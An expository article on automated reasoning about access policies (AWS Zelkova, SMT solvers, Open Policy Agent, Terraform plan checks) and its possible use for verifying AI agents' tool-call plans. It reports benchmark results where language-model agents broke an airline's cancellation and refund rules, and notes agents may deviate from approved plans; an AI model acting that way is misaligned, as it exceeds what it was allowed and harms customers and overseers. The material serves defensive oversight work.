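# Automated reasoning about access policies and its use for checking AI agents' plans

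## Access policies, tool-calling agents and the question that links them

Automated reasoning about access policies uses logic software to work out what a set of permission rules allows. Large computer systems have thousands of these rules, such as who may read a file, who may delete a database and from which network an employee may log in. People make mistakes when they write the rules, and one mistake can leave a company's files open to anyone on the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a tool called Zelkova that translates the rules into mathematical formulas and proves things about them. Zelkova was already doing this many millions of times a day in 2018, according to *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues.

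More recently, researchers have tried similar methods on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling other software. An agent that serves an airline's customers must also follow rules, and the airline would like to know before the agent breaks one.

### Requests and policies

A request is one attempt to act, described by who acts (the principal), what they do (the action), what they do it to (the resource), and the circumstances (the context), such as the time or the network address. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026) made this division an industry standard in *Authorization API 1.0*, where the principal is called the "subject". One of their examples is a check on whether the user alice@example.com may read account 123 at a certain time. The answer is true or false.

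The software that produces the answer is called a policy engine. Open Policy Agent is a well-known open-source example. The engine bases its answer on the request and an access policy, which is a set of formal statements that each allow or deny some class of requests. A separate component, usually the application that received the request, then allows or blocks it. Many organizations keep their policies in files with version histories and tests, as they do with other code. This practice is known as policy-as-code.

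Backes and colleagues give a small example. A university course keeps its files in a folder named cs240, and the policy has two statements:

- Allow everyone to read anything in cs240.
- Deny students the file Answer.pdf.

A student who asks for the answers matches both statements, and someone who asks for a file in another folder matches neither, so the engine needs conventions for both situations. Under default deny, it refuses every request that no statement allows. A single matching deny statement also overrides any number of matching allow statements, regardless of their order. AWS (2025) documents both conventions for its own services, with an exception for an account's root user, who has full access. Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, also follows them. One attraction of default deny is that people complain when a forgotten allow statement locks them out, whereas an allow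 statement that is too wide produces no complaints.

### Evaluation and analysis

Evaluation means deciding whether to allow one concrete request. If a student asks to read Answer.pdf, the deny statement matches and the engine denies the request. If a teaching assistant asks to read the same file, the engine allows it. The engine only has to compare a few known values with a few statements.

Analysis means answering a question about all the requests that a policy could allow, such as whether anybody outside the course can read the files. Here they can, because the allow statement covers everyone and the deny statement names only students. An outsider can open the class roster and also the answer sheet that students may not see. The policy's author surely did not intend this, yet both evaluations in the previous paragraph came out as intended.

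Checking a policy by trying every possible request is infeasible, because names and file paths can take more forms than any computer could list. Backes and colleagues mention AWS customers who tried this and soon found it intractable. Policy analysis therefore requires a method that covers all the cases without testing each one.

### What an SMT solver does

That method is the SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). The solver takes a formula with unknowns in it, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that no such values exist. Let *h* be a whole number and take the formula

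*h* > 24 and *h* ≤ 48.

The solver reports "satisfiable" and supplies a value, such as *h* = 25. If 24 replaces the 48, it reports "unsatisfiable", since no number is both above 24 and at most 24. The solver applies the laws of arithmetic to the constraints themselves instead of testing numbers one at a time, so one short derivation rules out infinitely many candidates. The "theories" in the name are bodies of such laws for whole numbers, strings of text and other kinds of data.

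A solver looks for examples, whereas a security team wants a universal statement, such as "every request that the policy allows is acceptable". Negation connects the two. The universal statement is true exactly when no request is both allowed and unacceptable:

∀*q* (allowed(*q*) → acceptable(*q*)) is equivalent to ¬∃*q* (allowed(*q*) ∧ ¬acceptable(*q*)).

The team gives the solver the formula "allowed and not acceptable". If the solver finds it unsatisfiable, the property holds because no request violates it. If the solver finds it satisfiable, it returns values that form a counterexample, a concrete request that violates the property.

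Back to the course folder. Write *p* for the principal and *r* for the file. The policy allows a read when

*r* is in cs240 ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer.pdf).

An administrator can check that no student can read the answers by adding the violation, *p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer.pdf, as a further condition. The combined conditions contradict each other, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. To check that only students and teaching assistants can read the files, the administrator instead adds *p* ≠ student ∧ *p* ≠ assistant. This time the conditions can be satisfied, and the solver might return *p* = visitor, *r* = ClassRoster.pdf, which shows that the policy lets a visitor read the class roster.

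Some formulas are so hard that a solver stops without an answer. A proof also applies only to the formula, so if the translation from policy to formula drops a condition, the proof will be about a different policy from the one in use.

### Tool calls, plans and an airline's three rules

A language model produces text, so developers let it act by connecting it to tools. These are ordinary functions, such as "look up a reservation", each with a name and a list of arguments. The model's input includes a description of every tool. The model can output a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates either another call or a message to the user.

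Many agents continue like this, one call at a time. Others first produce a plan, which describes the tool calls they intend to make, with their order and conditions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of concrete actions. This definition is a little narrow for real tasks, where the right next step often depends on what a tool returns. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graph in which each edge carries at most one action, and conditions on the data collected so far determine which edge the agent may follow.

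Consider an airline whose service agent can look up reservations, check whether a passenger has already flown any part of a trip, cancel reservations and pay refunds. It works under three rules, which He and colleagues took from a longer airline policy:

- **The 24-hour rule.** The agent may cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking.
- **The flown-check rule.** Before it cancels, the agent must check that the passenger has flown none of the flights.
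- **The refund rule.** The refund amount must come from the reservation record, and not, for example, from a figure that the customer typed.

A customer writes, "Cancel my reservation and refund me." Under a compliant plan, the agent looks up the reservation, checks whether the passenger has flown any part of it, and computes the hours since booking. If the passenger has flown none of it and the booking is at most 24 hours old, the agent cancels the reservation and then refunds the amount on record. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

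The common way to impose such rules is to paste them into the model's standing instructions. This makes compliant output more likely, and much more likely with a good model, but no component checks the call against the rules before the function runs. A cancellation function with no check of its own will cancel any reservation whose number it receives. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) argue in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* that this approach also becomes more brittle as policies grow longer, because the model has to keep track of many interacting rules over a long conversation.

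He and his colleagues measured how often it fails. They gave four models the airline policy as text, with no other safeguard, and counted violations of 24 formulas they derived from it. Their measure is conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no formalized rule.

| Model, rules in the instructions only | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
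| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 82% |

Three of these four models are small and cheap, all four ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed, and stronger models have come out since. Some of the violations may also have been harmless, since skipping a required check counts as a violation even if the check would have passed. Still, the largest model broke a rule in nearly one task in five. Better models should lower that rate, but a low rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the rules, and a cancelled reservation may be hard to restore.

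### The airline benchmark

The tasks in that experiment come from τ²-bench (read "tau-squared-bench"), which many studies of rule-following agents use. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench, an earlier benchmark that simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model from a script, calls tools that read and change a mock database, and must follow a written policy. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a policy document of 1,242 words, by the count of Winston and colleagues. Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

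Scoring depends mainly on the state of the database when the conversation ends, so an agent can pass a task even if it breaks a rule along the way. For example, if it cancels an eligible reservation without checking for flown flights, the final database is still correct. This is why He and colleagues report completion and conformance separately.

The benchmark also measures repeated success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to pick *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to pick *k* of the attempts. Three successes in four attempts give 3/4 for pass^1, 1/2 for pass^2, 1/4 for pass^3 and 0 for pass^4.

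The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average score. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Because the first agent fails predictably, an airline could use it and send the tasks it cannot do to a person. When Winston and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks with the policy only in its instructions, its score fell by 40% between pass^1 and pass^4.

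Scores have climbed quickly. In mid-2025, Barres and colleagues reported a pass^1 of 56% for GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) reran the English original with newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both scored 87.3%.

That is close to the ceiling, because some of the tasks are defective. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks are invalid. In some, the customer's script does not specify which of several payment cards to use, so an agent can match the reference solution only by luck. They also found that the benchmark wrongly treats an empty reply as a technical error, retries it, and drops the attempt if the error persists. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, gave empty replies in 75 of 150 airline attempts and scored 93.3%, but it scored 28.7% when those attempts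 were counted as failures.

The simulated customer is another source of noise. Barres and colleagues checked 100 airline conversations by hand and found customer errors in 47 of them, 13 serious enough to make the task impossible. The benchmark also has only 50 tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### From requests to plans

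A tool call is much like an access request. When an agent cancels a reservation, the agent is the principal, cancelling is the action, the reservation is the resource, and the time since booking is part of the context. Under this mapping, the 24-hour rule is an ordinary access rule that a policy engine could evaluate on every call.

The other two rules fit less well. The flown-check rule for cancellations depends on an earlier call and what it returned, and the refund rule depends on where a number came from. A request contains this information only if some component has recorded it and put it there.

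Access policies and agents' plans also differ in ways that affect analysis. An access policy is written in a formal language, which in AWS's case has no loops, and each request arrives complete. The airline's policy is written in English. A model writes a new plan for each task, and the branch the agent will take depends on results that do not exist until the tools run. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gave formal safety guarantees for a whole task. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans, as opposed to single actions, among the most important open problems.

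Can the automated reasoning that works for access policies also check AI agents' plans? Given an agent's plan and an organization's rules, a solver would have to prove, before the first tool call, that no execution of the plan breaks a rule, or else produce an execution that does.

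## How Open Policy Agent decides a request or a deployment plan

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a policy engine that accepts any structured data and has no built-in concept of a principal, an action or a resource. The same engine can therefore decide whether a user may open a file or whether a company may make a planned change to its cloud servers. Checking planned server changes is the closest equivalent in ordinary software practice to checking an AI agent's plan before the agent starts. Some developers now also use OPA to check agents' tool calls before they run.

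The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that hosts much of the software behind cloud services, ranks OPA as "graduated", its most mature grade. In August 2025 Apple hired OPA's main developers, three of whom wrote a note to users (Open Policy Agent, 2025). Some users worried about the project's future, but it has stayed with the foundation and still gains features, such as an "or" keyword recently added to Rego, its policy language.

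### From input to decision

An application that needs a decision sends OPA an input and a query that names the rule to evaluate. The input is usually JSON, a common text format for nested names and values. OPA may also store data, such as a table of employees' roles. It evaluates the rule against the input and the stored data and returns the result. According to OPA's documentation, the result can be a yes or no, but it can also be a list of violations with an explanation of each.

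The airline's 24-hour rule takes a few lines of Rego (pronounced "ray-go"):

```
package airline

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "cancel_reservation"
    input.context.hours_since_booking <= 24
}
```

Every line between the braces must be true for the rule to produce a result. Suppose a customer booked 30 hours ago and the agent tries to cancel. The action matches, but 30 is more than 24, so the rule produces nothing and OPA returns the default, false. If the customer booked 10 hours ago, both lines are true and OPA returns true. If there were a second rule named "allow", OPA would return true when either rule succeeded.

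Rules can also contain variables. OPA's documentation gives an example with lists of servers, ports and networks, and a policy that no server reachable from the internet may use the insecure protocol http. The rule describes a server that uses http and has a port that belongs to a public network. OPA searches the lists for values that fit the whole description and finds the server "ci", whose port p2 belongs to the public network net3. The server "app" uses the same port but only safer protocols, so it passes.

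Rego takes this style from Datalog, a database query language in which a program is a set of if-then rules. The answer is everything that follows from the rules and the data. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego extends Datalog to nested documents such as JSON. Unlike an SMT solver, OPA tries only values that occur in the input and the stored data.

### When the result is undefined

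If the application doesn't send the hours since booking, the rule refers to a missing field, whose value Rego treats as undefined rather than false. Any comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, even "not equal". The allow rule therefore produces no value, and OPA returns the default, which is a refusal. Without the default line, OPA would return an empty answer, and the application's programmer would have to decide what that means.

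The default line is less protection than it seems. Here is the same rule, written as a prohibition:

```
default allow := false

deny if input.context.hours_since_booking > 24

allow if {
    input.action == "cancel_reservation"
    not deny
}
```

The two versions agree on every request that includes the hours. But when the hours are missing, the deny rule is undefined, and "not" makes an undefined result true, so OPA allows the cancellation. The policy still begins with a default of false, so a reviewer who checks only for that line will miss the problem.

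Errors have the same effect. When one of Rego's built-in functions fails, for instance because it receives a malformed login token, its result is undefined and evaluation continues. This is safe in a rule that grants permission, but in a rule that denies it, the error can remove the denial. OPA's language guide includes a deny rule that checks a user's location and puts the user's name in the error message. If the request lacks a name, the function that builds the message fails and the rule doesn't deny the request, even when the user's location should have caused a denial. A newer way of building strings inserts "<undefined>" for the missing name and keeps the denial. Developers can also switch on a strict mode, in which a failing built-in function stops the evaluation with an error.

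Another common mistake is writing a rule that checks for some matching item when it should check every item. Suppose a company forbids any application called "bitcoin-miner", and an employee writes a rule that holds when an application's name differs from "bitcoin-miner". Rego makes the rule true if at least one application fits, so it holds whenever the company runs any other application, even if it also runs the miner. The keyword "every" expresses the intended meaning, but a statement about every item in an empty list is true. A rule that every flight in the reservation must be unflown would therefore pass if the application sent no flights.

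### Partial evaluation

OPA can also evaluate a policy with only part of the input. The caller marks some values as unknown, and OPA evaluates everything that does not depend on them. It then returns a simpler policy containing only the undecided conditions. In the airline's case, if the action is known to be a cancellation and the hours are unknown, OPA removes the condition on the action and keeps "hours since booking at most 24". If the action is a refund, the rule fails whatever the hours are, and nothing remains.

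One use is filtering a database. Open Policy Agent's *Evaluating a Data Filter Policy* works through a policy with three alternatives for including a record:

- The record belongs to the user, and the user's budget is not low.
- The record belongs to the user, the budget is low, and the price is under 500.
- The product is free.

The user is Dana and her budget is low, but the records are unknown. OPA discards the alternative for larger budgets, because its condition on the budget is false. It keeps the rest as

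(name = "dana" AND price < 500) OR price = "free".

The database can apply this condition and return only the records that the policy includes, so the application doesn't have to query OPA about each one.

Simplifying a policy in advance also makes decisions faster. When OPA's developers introduced the feature, they timed a policy with 2,000 roles and 2,000 assignments of roles to users. Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation* reports that a decision took 45 milliseconds normally and 0.06 milliseconds with the simplified policy. The simplification took 32 seconds, and OPA has to repeat it when the roles change. These figures come from a very early version of OPA, but the method always requires time up front to make later decisions faster.

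Partial evaluation is a modest form of analysis because its result can cover many requests at once. If nothing remains of a policy, no values of the unknowns can make it allow the request. But conditions can remain even when no values satisfy them, because OPA saves conditions it cannot yet compute and does not reason about them. For example, if "hours > 30" and "hours ≤ 24" both remained, OPA would keep them, whereas an SMT solver would find the contradiction.

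### A limit on a whole plan

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud infrastructure. A team describes the servers, networks and permissions it wants. Terraform compares this description with its record of what already exists and works out which items to create, update or delete. It can save this list as a plan without making any of the changes. Another command converts the plan to JSON, and OPA can then take the entire plan as input.

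Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* is a tutorial with a policy that limits how much one plan may change. Each type of change has a weight:

| | Create | Modify | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-scaling group (servers that AWS adds and removes with demand) | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Single server | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The plan's score is the sum of the weights of its changes. OPA approves the plan if the score is below 30 and the plan makes no changes to IAM, the AWS service that manages access policies.

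The tutorial's first plan creates one auto-scaling group and one server. It scores 10 + 1 = 11, and OPA approves it. A larger plan creates three groups and one server. It scores 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, and OPA refuses it. The larger plan breaks the limit only when its four changes are scored together, since none scores more than 10 alone.

A check on one change at a time could keep a running total, but it would find the problem late. If Terraform created the server first and then the groups, the total would rise from 1 to 11, 21 and then 31. The check would block the last group after Terraform had already created the server and two groups, which may be worse than carrying out all of the plan or none of it. Because OPA checks the whole plan, it can refuse it before anything changes.

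Someone could get around the limit by splitting the plan in two. A plan with one group and one server scores 11, a plan with the other two groups scores 20, and OPA approves both. To prevent this, the policy would need a record of recent plans as part of its data. This loophole matters less if the aim is to save reviewers' time, and the tutorial suggests using the score to approve routine changes automatically. A plan over the limit could then go to a human reviewer. The tutorial also suggests different limits for different users.

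HashiCorp has its own policy engine for this purpose, called Sentinel. In HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, Sentinel runs after Terraform makes a plan and before it applies the plan. An organization can choose how strictly Sentinel enforces each policy. A failed "hard-mandatory" policy stops the run until someone fixes the problem, while an authorized person may override a failed "soft-mandatory" one. The service also accepts OPA policies, as described in HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. In 2026 the company added a third option, tfpolicy, which InfoQ (2026) reports is in public beta. Its policies use the same language as Terraform's configuration files, so teams don't need to learn Rego or Sentinel's language.

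Checking a deployment plan is useful only if Terraform then does what the plan lists. A HashiCorp tutorial shows that when Terraform saves a plan, it prints a command for applying it "to perform exactly these actions". Terraform is ordinary software and follows the saved file, but an AI agent may write a plan and then make a different tool call halfway through. Checking an agent's plan is therefore of little use unless other software makes the agent follow it.

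### Values known only after applying

Some values that a policy would need do not exist when Terraform makes the plan. For example, AWS assigns a new server's identifier and network address when it creates the server. Terraform uses placeholders for these values and displays them as "(known after apply)". HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that adding a known number to an unknown one gives an unknown result, and any setting that depends on that result is also unknown.

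These gaps are easy to overlook in the JSON version of a plan. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the planned values omit unknown values or set them to null, so they look the same as values that nobody set. A separate part of the file, "after_unknown", marks which values are unknown until the plan is applied. In the forum thread *JSON plan output data missing?*, a user shows a plan in which even a disk's encryption setting is known only after applying. The JSON doesn't list the setting and only marks the disk's details as unknown.

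A company might require encrypted disks but receive a plan in which the encryption setting is missing. A policy that refuses plans in which encryption is false would let this plan pass, because comparing the missing setting with false gives an undefined result. A policy that accepts only plans in which encryption is true would refuse it, even if the disk would have turned out encrypted. Neither policy can determine whether the disk will be encrypted, because the plan doesn't contain that information. A more careful policy would also read the "after_unknown" part and send the plan to a person, or the company could check the disk once it exists. Terraform's own checks have a separate status, "unknown", for conditions that can't be evaluated until the plan is applied.

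An agent's plan has the same gaps, and how much they matter depends on the rule. The refund amount is unknown until the airline's agent looks up the reservation, but the plan can state that the amount will come from the reservation record, which is all the refund rule requires. Terraform's format similarly lists the other items that a setting refers to, even when the setting's value is unknown. A policy could therefore check that a disk uses the company's approved encryption key before that key has an identifier. The 24-hour rule is harder because it depends on the value itself. An agent's plan can only satisfy it by including a condition that the checker understands, such as "cancel if the booking is at most 24 hours old".

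Terraform requires the number of copies of a resource to be known when it makes the plan, so OPA can always add up the weights of the listed changes. An agent's plan to "refund every passenger on the cancelled flight" contains no such number until the agent has looked up the passengers. Terraform's plan can still list changes that do not happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes one that listed two changes when only one took place, because a value that Terraform had to read again had not changed. This error is safe for a policy that sets an upper limit, because it overstates the total. A plan can also be marked incomplete, which means that at least one more round of planning is expected. An approval then covers only the current round.

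### Plans that go stale

Hours or days may pass between making a plan and applying it, and a colleague may change the same infrastructure in the meantime. To detect such changes, Terraform uses two values from the state, its record of what exists: a serial number that rises with each new version, and an identifier for the whole series of versions. Terraform copies both values into the plan when it saves it, and refuses to apply the plan unless both exactly match the latest state, as the user apparentlymart explains in a reply to kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. HCP Terraform also discards a saved plan as soon as another run has changed the state, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

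The comparison is crude, since a change to an unrelated server also makes the plan stale. This does little harm, because Terraform can make a new plan for OPA to check. With a finer comparison, Terraform would have to work out which parts of the state matter to the plan, and a mistake could lead it to apply an outdated plan.

A more serious limit is that the serial number tracks Terraform's record, and the real infrastructure can change without that record changing. If an engineer deletes a server by hand on the AWS website, the number stays the same and an older saved plan still counts as fresh. Since version 0.15.4, Terraform has reported such changes when it detects them, as IBM's *New Feature* describes, but it does so while making a new plan.

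An airline could copy the idea by storing a version number with each reservation and refusing to cancel if the number has changed since the agent made its plan. This check would detect a colleague's edit to the booking, but not that a deadline has passed. If the agent plans a cancellation 23 hours after booking and carries it out two hours later, it breaks the 24-hour rule even though nobody has changed the record. The agent, or a gate in front of it, would have to recompute the hours since booking just before cancelling.

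### What tests leave open

Developers test Rego policies much as they test other code. The keyword "with" substitutes chosen values for the input or stored data, so a developer can check that Bob may read a page but not delete it. It can also replace the current time, to test a weekend rule on a weekday. These tests take little effort and catch many mistakes when someone edits a policy. But each test covers only one request, which someone had to think of.

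The Terraform tutorial shows that OPA can approve a dangerous plan. OPA approves the tutorial's small plan and refuses its large one, as intended. The policy is also meant to refuse any plan that touches IAM, but it checks only for changes whose type is exactly "aws_iam". Terraform's real types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role" and "aws_iam_policy", so the rule never matches. A plan that only creates a new role with full administrator rights scores 0, and OPA approves it. OPA would also approve a plan to delete all of a company's databases, because the policy gives databases no weight.

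A developer who remembered to test the IAM rule might well copy the type "aws_iam" from the policy into the test, and the test would pass. To find the mistake without guessing the right test, the developer has to check whether any plan could change permissions and still get approval. OPA has no function for this check, and Rego, whose built-in functions can fetch web pages, is hard to analyse completely. AWS's access policies are easier to analyse because their language is much smaller.

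## How Zelkova reasons about every possible request

Each allow or deny statement in AWS's policy language lists the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may set conditions, for example on the request's network address. The language has no loops, and it can compare numbers but not add them. These restrictions let Backes and colleagues translate a whole policy into one logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

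### The formula for a policy

If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the allow statements of a policy and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are its deny statements, the formula is

(*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …).

The formula is true when at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does. It therefore encodes both of AWS's conventions, that requests are denied by default and that deny statements override allow statements.

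Each statement is in turn a formula about the principal *p*, the action *a*, the resource *r* and the conditions:

(*p* is a listed principal) ∧ (*a* is a listed action) ∧ (*r* is a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds).

A statement applies to a request only if all four of its parts match, but a list matches if any one of its entries does. Adding a name to a list therefore makes the statement apply to more requests, and adding a condition makes it apply to fewer. If the statement is a denial, adding a name makes the policy as a whole allow fewer requests, and adding a condition makes it allow more.

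### Comparing two policies

The basic operation in Zelkova is a comparison of two policies. Take the policy for the cs240 course folder, which lets everyone read everything except that students may not read Answer.pdf, and call it *Y*. Backes and colleagues compare it with a stricter policy *X*:

- Allow students to read Exam.pdf.
- Allow teaching assistants to read Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf.

All the statements concern reading, so the action can be left out. The formulas are then

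*X*: (*p* = student ∧ *r* = Exam.pdf) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = Exam.pdf ∨ *r* = Answer.pdf))

*Y*: *r* is in cs240 ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer.pdf).

To check whether *Y* allows everything that *X* allows, which is the implication *X* → *Y*, Zelkova has a solver look for a request that satisfies *X* ∧ ¬*Y*. A request can fail *Y* in two ways. The file may be outside cs240, but *X* allows only files inside it. Or a student may be asking for Answer.pdf, but *X* lets students read only Exam.pdf. Both cases contradict *X*, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the implication holds.

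The reverse implication, *Y* → *X*, fails. A visitor's request to read Exam.pdf satisfies *Y* ∧ ¬*X*, because *Y* allows everyone and *X* has no clause about visitors. In the terms of S3, AWS's file storage service, the folder is publicly readable.

After checking both implications, Zelkova can report that the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable (each allows something that the other does not). The wording of the policies does not affect the result, so two policies with no line in common can be equivalent. Administrators can also write a security requirement as a second policy, called a boundary policy, and compare their real policy with it.

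In 2018 Zelkova returned only the verdict. The solver had found a specific request that made the check fail, but showing it to the user was still future work. That request would not always have been the one an administrator most needed to see. For example, a student reading ClassRoster.pdf also satisfies *Y* ∧ ¬*X*, but an administrator who saw only that request might miss that the whole folder is public.

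### Earlier tools and their limits

Researchers had been comparing policies by meaning for more than a decade. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for XACML, a standard policy language. Margrave creates a true-or-false variable for every attribute value in the policy, such as "the role is student" or "the action is assign". It then builds a decision diagram, in which each node tests one variable and each path ends in a decision. Paths that continue in the same way share their nodes, which usually keeps the diagram small. One policy in the paper, from a program that manages academic conferences, has 50 variables, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of values, but its diagram has only 1,268 nodes. Margrave built the diagram in two seconds and then checked each of twelve properties in less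 than a millisecond.

Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy when nobody has stated a property to check. In one example, a university lets faculty assign grades, and an administrator carelessly gives teaching assistants the same rights. Margrave lists eight newly permitted combinations, four of which involve final grades, which assistants should never assign. An administrator could notice this without ever having written a rule about final grades. But someone has to read the list, which Margrave printed as rows of zeros and ones.

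Giving every value its own variable works for roles and actions, but not for a condition such as "age below 18". *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) handled more of XACML. A SAT solver is simpler than an SMT solver because its variables can only be true or false. To represent text and numbers with these variables, Hughes and Bultan limited each unknown value to a fixed number of possibilities.

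Their example shows how limiting the length of text in the analysis can hide an error. An election policy says that voters must be at least 18 and must not have voted already. A second policy lets people look up the results, and the combined policy permits any request that either one permits. XACML allows several actions in one request, so a 17-year-old who has already voted can ask to vote and to see the results at the same time, and the combined policy permits it any number of times. An analysis that considers only text of fewer than six characters misses this error because it leaves out "getresult", the action for seeing the results.

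An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, so a search with such a limit is unsound for text of unlimited length. Hughes and Bultan's tool could also report impossible violations. It treated "age below 18" and "age below 21" as separate true-or-false unknowns, so unless someone added the rule that anyone under 18 is also under 21, the solver could return a counterexample in which a person is under 18 but not under 21. An analysis that never reports an impossible violation is called complete. False alarms waste time, but unsoundness is worse for security because nobody investigates a policy that has passed. The bounded search still covers far more requests than a few hand-written tests, and Hughes and Bultan saw no false alarms in their experiments.

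*Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) describes SecGuru, which analyses the firewall rules of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. SecGuru's data is easier to handle than Zelkova's because a network address has 32 bits and a port number has 16, so an SMT solver can cover all possible values without an artificial limit. For one type of firewall, SecGuru's formula, like Zelkova's, is true when at least one allow rule matches and no deny rule does. Routers instead apply the first rule that matches, so their formula has to follow the order of the rules.

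Because one example reveals little about how two versions of a rule list differ, SecGuru also reports whole blocks of packets (units of network traffic). It finds a packet that one version accepts and the other rejects, then widens the range of each field, such as the address or the port, for as long as every packet in the block is still part of the difference. It reports the block, excludes it and looks for another packet. The resulting list of blocks looks much like the rules that network engineers write. Azure's engineers had one list of more than 3,000 rules that had grown over several years and often caused outages when someone changed it. Using SecGuru to check each change, they cut it to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage. Azure's network checks later grew to around a billion small solver queries a day, according to *Supercharging Plant Configurations using Z3*.

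AWS policies identify people, files and networks by text that can contain wildcards, so Zelkova needed solvers that could reason about strings of any length.

### Wildcards, patterns and addresses

In an AWS policy, `*` stands for any number of characters, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one. Zelkova turns simple patterns into conditions on how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends. The pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "*r* begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`", a form that solvers handle quickly.

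The translation is easy to get slightly wrong. The pattern `ab*bc` requires two b's, so the string `abc` does not match it, even though `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`. Zelkova therefore requires that *r* begin with `ab`, end with `bc`, and not be `abc`.

The method fails with three stars. For `a*b*c*d`, a formula that only requires the string to contain a b and a c would also accept `acbd`, where they come in the wrong order. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a `?`, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns. It also uses them when a policy makes both a case-sensitive and a case-insensitive comparison of the same value. Converting everything to lower case would break the case-sensitive comparison, so Zelkova lists both forms of each letter for the case-insensitive one, as in `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`.

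Zelkova represents a network address as 32 bits. The range `11.22.33.0/24` contains all addresses whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0, so the formula for this range sets the last eight bits of an address to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. The formula for the wider range `11.22.0.0/16` compares only the first 16 bits. From these two formulas, a solver can prove that every address in the first range is also in the second, without checking the 256 addresses one by one.

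### When a value is missing

A request doesn't always contain every value that a condition refers to. Zelkova therefore uses two unknowns for each such value: whether the request contains it, and what it is. An ordinary test for equality becomes

exists ∧ value = *v*.

AWS also has operators that accept a request in which the value is missing. For these, the formula is

exists → value = *v*,

which is true whenever "exists" is false.

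Backes and colleagues show how much depends on this with a policy for SQS, an AWS service that passes messages between programs. The owner of a queue wants to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". Two policies look suitable. Both allow everyone to send a message, on a condition about its source:

| Operator in the policy | Formula | Who can send |
|---|---|---|
| `ArnEquals` | exists ∧ source = mytopic | Only mytopic |
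| `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` | exists → source = mytopic | mytopic, and anyone who gives no source |

The prefix "ForAllValues" requires every source in the request to be mytopic. A request with no source passes, for the same reason that a Rego rule about every flight passes when the list of flights is empty. Anyone can therefore send messages to the second queue. Zelkova's check for public queues correctly reports that the second policy allows public access and the first does not.

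Some AWS customers had written scripts that searched their policies for dangerous patterns, such as a wildcard in place of the principal. Both queue policies contain that wildcard. A script that always flags it raises a false alarm about the first policy, but one that ignores it when there is a condition on the source misses the problem in the second. A developer could add a special case for "ForAllValues", but would first have to know about the problem. The solver needs no special case because the formula already covers requests with no source.

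As in Rego, a missing value can also prevent a denial from applying. For example, a statement that denies requests from a particular network does not apply to a request that doesn't specify a network.

### Hard problems and fast answers

Because policies can contain wildcards, the question Zelkova answers is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in some cases. Someone could therefore write a policy that would take Zelkova's solvers years to analyze.

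Backes and colleagues timed a random sample of one million real questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them in less than 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy, translate it and return the answer. One reason is that people write fairly simple policies. When no violating request existed, the researchers found that the contradiction was always in the simple parts of the formula, such as two different values required for the same field, so the solver could stop without working through the complicated patterns. This speed depends on how AWS's customers write policies, and someone could still slow Zelkova down by deliberately writing a hard one.

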